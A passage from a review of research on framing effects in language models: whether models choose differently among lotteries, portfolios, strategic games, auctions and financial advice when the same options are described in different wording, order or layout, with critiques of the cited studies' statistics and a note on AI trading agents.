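| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

When the same portfolio is listed twice, a score of 1 means a model picks each letter equally often. Most of the models score close to 0, so they nearly always pick the same letter. This by itself doesn't harm the investor, who gets the same portfolio either way. Buchanan and Foster also say the bias has no economic consequence, because models show it only when the portfolios are identical.

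Their own appendix contradicts this. For the seven open models, it reports how often a model picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different portfolio each time. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility. Switching between portfolios of equal utility makes the outcome no worse by the model's valuation, although the investor might value them differently. The 14% is more serious because the order of the list decided a trade-off between risk and return.

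The score for identical portfolios is also a poor guide to how much position matters. Llama 3.1 8B has the best such score in the table, and being listed first adds only 0.17 to an option's score, compared with 1.38 in Qwen 3 14B. But Llama's option scores also barely respond to the portfolios themselves. Relative to that response (α divided by κ), being listed first has the same effect as about 4.5 units of utility in Llama and 2.2 in Qwen 3 14B, where a unit is roughly one percentage point of return. Position decided a similar share of their trade-offs, 14% for Llama and 16% for Qwen 3 14B. These averages depend somewhat on which pairs the researchers include. For Qwen 3 8B, the favoured position changed from first to second when they drew the pairs at random.

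Swapping the order of the options also swaps their letters, so the main design can't distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A. Using randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the preference is for position. Asking for an explanation before the choice increased the first option's advantage in three of four small models and produced a stronger preference for the second option in the fourth.

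The check that adds a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, tests more than description invariance because it changes the available options. Every model fell short on it. If it came from a single comparison, Gemma 4's score of 0.122 would mean that the odds between the original two portfolios changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%.

Finally, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude. For each training pair, they calculated the score gap implied by a target value of β and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. They added penalties for favouring a position and for reacting to a worse third portfolio. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models had estimated β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new pairs. These are close to the targets, but the reported standard errors are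 so small that both targets lie outside the 95% intervals, contrary to what the paper says. Scores for identical portfolios rose to about 0.99. The score for an added portfolio rose to 0.95 for the first target but fell to 0.80 for the second. All these tests used the same sentence format as the main experiment, so they don't show whether the trained attitude would persist in a different layout.

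### Sentences, lists and tables

No published experiment appears to give a model the same lotteries in both a table and prose. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents the history of a repeated game as either a table or a narrative, but this changes the format of the past moves, not the layout of the payoffs.

The closest evidence comes from a robustness check by Buchanan and Foster. They gave the open models the same portfolios in the original sentences, in slightly reworded sentences and in a compact list with entries such as "expected return = 5%". The list is not a grid, but it removes most of the prose. They report the fitted parameters for each layout, and it takes a further step to see what these mean for a choice. Take a cautious portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 15% and 50%. The difference in return is 10, and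 the difference in R is 2,725 − 125 = 2,600. With the effect of position removed and a temperature of 1, the probability of choosing the risky portfolio is

1 / (1 + exp(−κ (10 − 2,600 β))).

| Model | Original sentences | Reworded sentences | Compact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 13% | 46% | 46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 71% | 94% | 47% |

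These are predictions from the fitted formula, not observed choices, but the formula accounts for at least three quarters of the variation in scores in every case. Layout makes a considerable difference to three of the four models. Estimated risk aversion alone would be a misleading measure of this effect. Llama's estimate falls by 98% between the original sentences and the list, but its predicted choices move by only 18 points because its scores respond weakly. Qwen's estimate rises by about a fifth, and its predicted choices move by 24 points.

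The middle column is a control that keeps the sentence format and changes only a few words, such as replacing "choose" with "select". These changes shift Ministral's choices as far as the list does, and Qwen's almost as far. The results therefore show sensitivity to wording in general, and give little reason to think that lists have an effect of their own.

### Stated chances and records of past results

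A prompt can also show what a lottery option paid in 20 or 100 earlier draws, instead of stating that it pays 5,000 with an 80% chance. People often choose differently in the two formats. Ge and colleagues compared the formats in 14 finished models and six intermediate versions saved during training, and gave the same three problems to 360 people.

The two formats are only roughly equivalent, because the frequencies in 20 draws can differ from the underlying probabilities. In the researchers' example, a 70% chance of $100 becomes a record with 15 wins in 20, which is 75%. The last column below gives the chance that the worse option has the higher average payoff in a random 20-draw record, assuming independent draws.

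| Higher expected value | Lower expected value | Chance that the record reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 (33.00) | 34% chance of 96 (32.64) | About 46% |
| 80% chance of 5,000 (4,000) | 3,500 for sure (3,500) | About 9% |
| 20% chance of 4 (0.80) | 10% chance of 7 (0.70) | About 41% |

A model that averages each record and picks the option with the higher average would therefore often choose differently from one that uses the stated percentages, and neither would be making a mistake. A record also leaves some doubt about the true odds, which a cautious chooser may dislike. The researchers used only four records of each length per problem, so luck in the draws could have affected the results. They could have made the formats exactly equivalent by listing the outcomes in the right proportions, such as 16 wins in 20 for an 80% chance, and telling the model that its payoff would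 be one entry picked at random.

The models fell into two groups. Across all the questions, the choices of the three models that reason before answering (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. For the four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose like people, whose choices had a correlation of at most 0.42 with those of any of the seven models. Reversing the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. In the portfolio study, the models that answered directly also tended to choose by position.

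All seven models chose less like an expected-value maximiser and more like people when records replaced percentages. Ge and colleagues call this the *description-history gap*. The gap was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, chose more like an expected-value maximiser when they saw records.

Sampling error can explain part of this, and it may be one reason why many models came closer to expected value with 100 draws than with 20. It can't explain why conversational models shifted so much more than reasoning models, because both saw the same records. The most likely reason is that averaging a long list is harder than multiplying two numbers. If so, the gap comes partly from calculation errors rather than from a response to the layout itself.

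Training for mathematical reasoning may explain the difference between the groups. Ge and colleagues compared related open models with different training, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its mathematical counterpart, and the "Instruct" and "Think" versions of Olmo 3 7B. The versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently fell into the reasoning group. Among the saved versions of Olmo 3, the pattern was already present after the first stage of training on worked examples, and later stages changed it little. With records, however, most of the open reasoning models also moved far from expected value. The training also leads these models to write out a calculation before they answer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of doing so from other effects of the training. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not have the same benefit, but the prompt asked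 for the letter "plus" the explanation, so a model could choose first and calculate afterwards.

### Layout in the models of 2026

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues ran the broadest test of layout on recent models, using each provider's default reasoning setting. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15. The researchers estimated the sure amount at which the model switched from the gamble, then repeated the test with 37 rewordings that kept the information the same, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". They also changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether all eleven sure amounts appeared in one prompt or in separate prompts. The table shows how many tokens the switching point moved, leaving out the most extreme fifth of the rewordings.

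| Model | Rewordings | Order | One prompt or eleven | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |

The accompanying text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four. This must be a slip, since larger numbers mean more movement. But some of that movement may be noise. Repeated measurements of Opus 5's switching point under identical conditions had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens. If that is the typical error of each estimate, chance alone would spread the middle 80% of estimates over about 0.8 tokens, nearly the figure for rewordings. The effects of order and of splitting up the prompt look too large to be explained by noise.

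The other three models made almost the same choices however this problem was presented. GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but preferred a sure 10, which equals the gamble's expected value. Wording can most easily change a choice when the options are tied, yet changing the order did not move the model's switching point, and neither did at least four fifths of the rewordings. However, the test used only one gamble with simple numbers, and it could not detect shifts too small to move a model's switching point to another whole token.

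## Do models play the same game alike under another description?

In a *game*, the result of a player's choice depends on what somebody else chooses. A *payoff table* lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. Two stories can have the same payoff table and still give a player different reasons to expect the other to cooperate, so showing that two descriptions are equivalent is harder for games than for lotteries.

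### Which changes leave a game the same?

Suppose two players choose at the same time between working alone and working together. The first amount in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other works alone | Other works together |
|---|---|---|
| **Work alone** | $4, $4 | $4, $0 |
| **Work together** | $0, $4 | $10, $10 |

A researcher can rename the two actions or list them in another order without changing the game. They can also swap the payoff table's rows and columns, as long as the players switch places too and each amount stays with the person who receives it. After any of these changes, every combination of choices still gives each person the same money.

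Game theorists also allow some changes to the numbers when these are utilities. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, review several competing definitions of "strategically equivalent" games. One requires each player to rank all of their strategies in the same order, whatever the other player does. Moulin and Vial proved in 1978 that two games meet this requirement exactly when each player's new utilities have the form

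ũ(a, b) = k u(a, b) + c(b), with k > 0,

where a is the player's own action and b is the other player's. The added amount c(b) can't affect the comparison between a player's own actions, because it is the same for all of them.

Multiplying sums of money is a different matter. If q is the probability that the other person works together, a player who counts only dollars should do the same when 10q is more than 4, so when q is above 40%. This remains true if every amount is 100 times larger. Now take a player who already has $100 and whose utility is the square root of her total wealth. If she thinks that q is 50%, she compares

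√104 = 10.20 with ½√110 + ½√100 = 10.24,

and works together. With amounts 100 times larger, she compares

√500 = 22.36 with ½√1,100 + ½√100 = 21.58,

and works alone. Her attitude to risk has not changed, and neither has her estimate of the other player. She switches because the stakes are higher.

A new description can also change the game while keeping its equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The game in the table has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both players work alone and one where both work together. Both remain equilibria if the pay for working alone rises from $4 to $9, but a player who maximises expected dollars must then be 90% sure that the other will choose to work together before doing the same.

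Two games can meet even Moulin and Vial's stricter condition and still differ in an important way when the payoffs are money. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. The shifted version below subtracts 3 from a player's payoff when the other cooperates and adds 3 when the other defects.

| Player's choice | Original, other cooperates | Original, other defects | Shifted, other cooperates | Shifted, other defects |
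|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Defecting gains the player 2 or 1 in both versions, so a selfish player treats them alike. But cooperating helps the other player in the original and harms them in the shifted version. Someone who cares about the other player could reasonably cooperate in the original and defect in the shifted version.

A strict test of description invariance therefore keeps each player's payoff from every combination of choices the same across descriptions. Even then, a description can lead a player to expect the other to cooperate, which makes cooperating a better choice. The prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner test for selfish players, since defecting pays them more whatever they expect the other player to do.

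### Multiplying the payoffs

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had pairs of models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs at a tenth of their normal size, normal size and ten times normal size. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank and Mistral Large defected more as they grew, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a later study of the same game, predicts that scaling the payoffs would not change rational agents' play at all.

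That prediction is right for selfish players in a single round, even if they dislike risk, because defecting pays more at every scale. It doesn't cover a player who would give up ten cents to help a stranger but not a thousand dollars. Over ten rounds, players may also cooperate because they hope the other player will cooperate in return, and larger stakes make cooperating for that reason riskier.

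The models may also have misread the numbers. The entries are penalties, so smaller is better, but Huynh and colleagues print them as payoffs. Anyone who read them as payoffs would see the labels reversed, with the "cooperative" option as the selfish one. In the Vietnamese version at the smallest scale, Claude appeared to seek high penalties. The table printed for that scale also swaps the two unequal outcomes. This is probably a misprint, but if the models saw the same table, they were playing a different game with no dilemma.

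*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models performed poorly when the researchers changed the payoffs but not the game's solution. The amounts at stake were different, so this is a sign of weak strategic reasoning rather than a framing effect.

### Forty descriptions of seven tasks

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) took seven tasks from experimental economics and produced 40 alternative descriptions of each, changing the story but not the amounts. ChatGPT wrote most of the descriptions. In the *dictator game*, for example, the model decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say in the decision. In one description, the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is surplus funds from a research project.

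For each description, Dong and colleagues drew many sets of amounts at random and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted two linear regressions that predicted the choice from the amounts alone. They fitted one to data from several descriptions and the other to data from a single description left out of the first. If the description makes no difference, both regressions should predict the same choices under the left-out description, apart from sampling error. They call this property *behavioural portability*.

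They measured the difference with *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers the new description ten times, giving $0 five times and $100 five times. The table shows how often each actual choice occurred with each prediction.

| Actual choice | Predicted choice | Regression from other descriptions | Regression from this description |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Low | 3 | 5 |
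| $0 | High | 2 | 0 |
| $100 | High | 5 | 5 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, divided by the number of answers: ½ × (2 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.2. So under any rule that scores each pair of prediction and choice from 0 to 1, the average scores of the two regressions can differ by at most 0.2.

The main experiment covered GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The researchers also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on three tasks. The first two columns of figures below combine each task's reported average with the reported effect of reasoning.

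| Task | What the model decides | Answers at once | Reasons first | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which of two lotteries to take | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | A number, aiming for a given multiple of the group's average | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Two-by-two game | Action A or B, given a payoff table | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Public goods | How much to put into a pool that grows and is shared by four | 0.50 | 0.43 | Not tested |
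| Ultimatum | How much to offer someone who can refuse, leaving both with nothing | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Dictator | How much to give away | 0.52 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some | 0.55 | 0.50 | Not tested |

Across all tasks, the average distance was 0.37 when the models answered immediately and 0.33 when they reasoned first. The effect of reasoning varied by task and model. For example, reasoning lowered Gemma's distance by 0.61 in the two-by-two game but raised it by 0.12 in the dictator game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when it leads a model to the payoffs and hurts when it elaborates on the story. In line with this, the models often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning for the ultimatum game and strategic equilibrium in their reasoning for the two-by-two game.

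The ranking of the tasks is less certain than it looks in the table, because the distance partly depends on how many answers a task allows. Both regressions use the same actual choices, so only their predictions can differ, and Dong and colleagues sort those predictions into 20 ranges. When a task has two possible answers, a prediction that moves up a range can cancel out one that moves down. Such cancelling is rare when nearly every answer is a different sum of money, so a prediction that changes range generally adds to the distance in full. The two tasks with only two answers have average distances of 0.05 and 0.20, while the four with hundreds or thousands of possible answers have averages between 0.46 and 0.53.

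Sampling error also pushes the distance above zero, because two regressions fitted to different samples rarely agree exactly, and the measure doesn't correct for this. The effect is much smaller on a more familiar measure, prediction error. Using a regression fitted to other descriptions instead of the new one increased the typical error by about 3% when models answered immediately and 1% when they reasoned first.

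The story did affect the choices, however. Dong and colleagues also compared predictions of new choices based on the amounts alone with predictions based on both the amounts and the description. Adding the description increased the explained share of variation by 7.6 percentage points when models answered at once and by 3.4 points when they reasoned first. In the two-by-two game, the increases were 18.4 and 1.7 points. That game provides the strongest evidence in the study that a story can draw a model's choices away from the payoffs and that reasoning can counteract this effect.

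These models could still fail the gift problem despite the low figure for lotteries. The researchers drew both lotteries at random, so one was often clearly better, and none of the example descriptions presents gains as losses.

### Must an aligned model ignore the description?

Dong and colleagues also argue that a model's sensitivity to descriptions is evidence of misalignment. They imagine an evaluator whose utility depends only on the payoffs. For any given payoffs, exactly one probability distribution over the available actions is best for this evaluator. An aligned model always follows that distribution, so it must behave the same way under every description with the same payoffs. If a model's behaviour changes with the description, it must depart from the best distribution under at least one of them.

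The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumption of a single best distribution is strong. Expected utility is an average, so if tossing a coin between two actions is optimal, always taking either one is also optimal, and the coin toss is only one of many optimal policies. Unless something limits how the model can randomise, a unique optimum therefore means that one action is best and an aligned model always takes it. A model that gives $400 on one run and $500 on the next for the same prompt would count as misaligned even if the story never changed.

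Whether there is a single best choice depends on the task and on what the evaluator wants. In the public goods task, each dollar in the pool becomes between $1.10 and $2.50, split four ways. The single best choice is to contribute nothing if the evaluator is selfish, and everything if the evaluator cares about the group's total. But in the dictator game, an evaluator who values every dollar equally, whoever gets it, is indifferent between all possible gifts. A model could be generous in one story and keep everything in another without making this evaluator worse off. Dong and colleagues accept in an appendix that when there is no single best choice, a model can vary with the wording and still be perfectly aligned in terms of utility.

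The assumption that only x matters is also questionable. The basic version of the ultimatum game describes the other player as an anonymous participant, while other versions describe a collaborator "who was also involved in the work". Many people would say a collaborator deserves more. A collaborator may also be more likely to refuse a low offer, in which case even a selfish player should offer more. The best offer may therefore differ between versions even though the payoff table is the same.

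### Friends, executives and voters

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compare the same games set in a meeting between chief executives and in a conversation between friends who want to reach a compromise. They read the results off charts that Lorè and Heydari published in 2024, rather than running any models themselves. The charts cover 300 answers for each combination of model, game and story. The table shows how often each model cooperated, first in the executive setting and then in the friends setting.

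| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift (best to do the opposite of the other player) | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt (best to do the same as the other player) | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight (cooperating always pays more) | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The average increase is 44 points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 because they reduced every difference by 30% as a precaution. They don't present that reduction as an estimate of any error, so the original figures are more informative.

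GPT-4's reversal in the prisoner's dilemma is hard to explain by expectations about the other player, since a selfish player should defect whatever the other does. The reversal could still be reasonable if the payoffs are amounts that each side receives, because people often care more about a friend's share than a rival company's. If the payoffs are utilities, they already include any concern for the friend, and the reversal is a failure of invariance. A prompt could remove this ambiguity by stating that the player's only goal is to maximise its own total.

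Stability alone is a poor measure of quality. GPT-3.5 gets the best robustness score of the three models, but in prisoner's delight, where cooperating always pays more, it defected in 81% of answers about executives and 57% of answers about friends. Its choices changed less between stories partly because it often ignored the payoffs in both.

Wang and Zhang (2026) found a larger shift in a vote on who lives and dies, reported in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models from 11 families to choose between options A and B, 20 times per model under each of two wordings. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses under one wording and 68.8% under the other, a gap of 64.5 points. Excluding refusals and other unusable responses widens the gap to 72 points.

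Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent and give a table to prove it. The intended rule is that people who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die unless at least half of all voters choose B. But each prompt leaves out part of this rule.

| | "Individual" wording | "Collective" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every living human must choose | Not stated |
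| Fate of someone who chooses A | Survives, stated outright | Must be inferred if A wins |
| Fate of B voters if B loses | They die | They die |
| Result if B wins | B voters' survival must be inferred | Everyone survives, stated outright |
| Exactly half choose B | B voters' survival must be inferred | Not covered |

The proof has a gap because a tie counts as a win for B in the researchers' table, but B needs more than 50% under the collective wording. This is very unlikely to matter in a vote of billions. The other omissions are more serious. Readers of the individual wording learn at once that choosing A guarantees survival. Readers of the collective wording have to infer this from the fact that only B voters die. They also learn that everyone survives if B wins, but not that everyone would survive if all voters chose A.

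Expectations about other voters matter here too, because someone who wants to save as many people as possible has a reason to vote for B only if B has a chance of winning. If other voters see the same prompt, the collective wording makes a win for B more likely, so this person could sensibly vote differently under the two wordings. A selfish voter has no such reason to switch, because A is the safer choice under both wordings.

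The experiment therefore shows that models respond strongly to which consequences a prompt states, but not that they choose differently when given the same complete information. In every usable answer, the 14 Claude models chose A under the individual wording and B under the collective one. Among DeepSeek's models, the share choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%. A test could isolate the framing effect by stating all the outcomes in both prompts and varying only their order or emphasis.

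Wang and Zhang also propose that framing effects are stronger when models can't communicate with one another. They did not test models that could communicate, so their results neither support nor contradict this.

### Dividing a pot of money

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the dictator game to ten models with public weights, varying the size of the pot and the model's role. The model advised Player A on how much to offer Player B, played as Player A, or played in the first person. The first-person wording includes, for example, a request to divide the money "between us", which makes the user the recipient. The table gives the share of the pot offered in each role, estimated from the researchers' regressions for answers without an explanation.

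| Model | Advises Player A | Takes the part of Player A | Plays in the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, so these models played the game much the same way when it was rescaled. The role made a large difference for several of them. Some of this may be appropriate, because an adviser is supposed to serve the client, whereas a player can choose to be generous with their own money. But that doesn't explain why Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% as Player A and only 16% in the first person.

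Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and offers it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. Otherwise, the trader sells at the full market price. As in the original game, the trader does best by offering no discount. Both Llama 4 models did this, and other models' discounts also moved towards zero.

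Apart from the size of the pot, the monetary payoffs match those of the original game, but the social situation differs. The original prompt presents a pot that two players "must divide", which suggests that both have some claim to it, while the trader already owns the position. Cook and colleagues wrote the disguised versions to increase the social distance between the parties, because people are less generous to those who feel remote. They also arrived at these prompts through a lot of trial and error, so we can't infer from the size of the shift how models respond to a typical rewording.

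Some of the generosity in the original version may have come from the models mistaking it for another game. One of Phi 4's explanations for offering 40% was that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if Player B refuses, but in this game a refusal leaves Player A with the whole pot. Cook and colleagues found signs in the models' reasoning that the currency version worked partly by steering them away from the published research on such games. If so, the new description corrected a misreading as well as changing the social setting.

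### Auctions with a known best bid

Auctions avoid many of these difficulties. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price the bidder pays, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. This holds whatever the others bid and however much the bidder dislikes risk.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran such auctions with three bidders, who each valued the item at between $0 and $49. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. With the standard rules, they bid an average of $2.67 below their value. The researchers then described the payoffs in several other ways.

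| Description | Average bid relative to value |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | −$2.67 |
| Gains: the bidder starts from zero and can only gain | −$2.51 |
| Losses: the bidder starts with a sum of money and may lose some of it | −$3.44 |
| Endowment: any payment comes out of an initial sum | −$3.40 |
| Comparison of the bidder's selling price with its buying price | −$2.17 |

The loss and endowment versions give the bidder some money at the start, so they may not be strictly equivalent to the standard rules. The starting money matters less than it would in a lottery, because the best bid is the same at any level of wealth. The differences between versions are also small compared with the $2.67 by which the models already missed the best bid. When Zhu and colleagues measured how far bids were from value in either direction and corrected for having tested many prompts, the endowment description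 had no statistically significant effect. Their experiment gives little evidence that gain and loss wording consistently affects bids.

Restating the payment rule as a "price to win" set by the highest competing bid also made no detectable difference. This tests description invariance more directly, because it replaces one statement of the rule with another. The average error was $3.20 with the usual statement and $3.55 with the new one.

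Changing how the models bid had a larger effect. In the "clock" version, the price rises in steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so the winner and the price follow the same rule as before. The average shortfall fell to about $0.50, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. The clock version changes the task as well as the wording, because the model makes a series of small decisions instead of naming one number. Still, the results show that much of the error came from difficulty working out the best bid rather than from a stable preference for low bids.

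Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes. They also tested more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Models that already bid close to their value had little room to improve, but they could still make errors if they misunderstood a description.

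## Does financial advice or delegated spending depend on the wording?

Most of the models in these experiments played for imaginary stakes, but some people now let models trade and spend real money. In September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Customers can ask the agent in plain English for a single trade, such as $200 of Ford stock, or set up a "Loop" that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. They can cap the size of trades and choose whether the agent must ask for approval first.

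Robinhood released a version for technical users in May, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts through it. Robinhood also lets agents shop with a virtual credit card, for example to buy a pair of trainers once the price drops below $300 (Robinhood, 2026). eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

British banks started later, and NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were still preparing trials with retail customers at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A year later, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that firms were moving from experiments to deployment. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest.

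More people seem willing to take financial advice from a model than to let it manage their savings. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and one in five are open to AI making decisions for them. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) describes a survey in which few people would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments.

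### The same odds and different advice

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether advice depends on wording. In one scenario, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The model has to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

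Each of the 240 scenarios, 60 from each of the four areas, appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models answered every prompt once, at temperature zero. This produced 6,644 complete groups of answers, each containing one model's valid advice on the same scenario and probability under every wording. The advice changed between wordings in 32.4% of these groups, which the table breaks down.

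| Advice under gain wording | Advice under loss wording | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| No, or uncertain | One step more favourable | 129 | 1.9% |
| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 | 0.6% |
| Any | The same | 4,491 | 67.6% |

Most of the changes went in the same direction. Leaving aside the 42 direct reversals, loss wording made the advice more negative in 1,982 groups and more positive in only 129. The share of "no" answers was 17 to 20 points higher under loss wording, and the share of "yes" answers was 8 to 11 points lower. (These are ranges because the paper doesn't break down the last 171 changes by direction and type.)

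How much the changes matter depends on how the answer is used. Someone asking for advice may well act differently after a "no" than after an "uncertain", but an agent that buys only after a "yes" would do nothing in either case. For that agent, the wording would have changed the action in 11% to 13% of groups, much less than 32.4% but many times the rate of direct reversals.

| Model | Advice changed | Direct reversals |
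|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The advice of two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed slightly more often than that of GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly. This is probably because the prompts give no amounts. A model can't calculate the expected value of a "positive financial outcome", so it has to guess how much the user might win or lose, and the wording can influence the guess. Models choose much more consistently when they have the numbers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used a stock-trading task with stated percentage gains and losses, in which GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the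 time in most conditions.

Zhang and colleagues give no separate rate for finance, so the 32.4% is an average over financial, medical, career and legal advice.

The models also rated choices as riskier under loss wording, by 0.29 points on average. The difference was largest at a 20% chance of success (0.54 points) and smallest at 80% (0.11 points). Three people who did not know which wording the model had seen rated 140 pairs of answers. They also judged that answers to the loss versions made the choice sound riskier, at 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

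Some of this caution could be reasonable. A user who brings up the chance of failure may be expressing doubt, and a good adviser would take that into account. This is the information leakage argument again, and it is stronger here than in the disease problem because the person asking chose the words. It is weaker when the percentage comes from a database or a product brochure, because the wording then gives no information about the client.

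Random variation between runs explains little of the effect. The researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers differed 7.1% of the time when the prompt was identical and 34.3% when the frame changed. We would see this 27-point difference if the wording always changed the advice in 27% of cases and had no effect in the rest. The rate at which answers changed between frames again varied widely by model, from 14.1% for Gemini to 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

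### Stating both chances

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios and three models. The first replaced the gain or loss sentence with one that gave both a 60% chance that the action would lead to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it wouldn't. The second kept the original sentence but told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, and to ignore whether the prompt described the outcome positively or negatively.

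| Prompt | Advice changed | Difference in risk rating (loss minus gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Both chances stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |
| Instruction to ignore the framing | 22.8% | 0.15 |

Stating both chances reduces disagreement by turning the gain and loss sentences into the same sentence. If nothing else in the prompt differs, the model receives identical prompts. The remaining 6.7% is about what disagreement between answers to the same frame would produce. The remedy removes the framing difference from the prompt without making the models less sensitive to framing.

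Rewriting percentages into a standard sentence is still a useful safeguard, since ordinary software can do it before passing a request to a model. But the standard sentence is also a frame, because it puts the chance of success first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the reverse order. All users would get the same advice for the same odds, but a different standard sentence might have made that advice more cautious.

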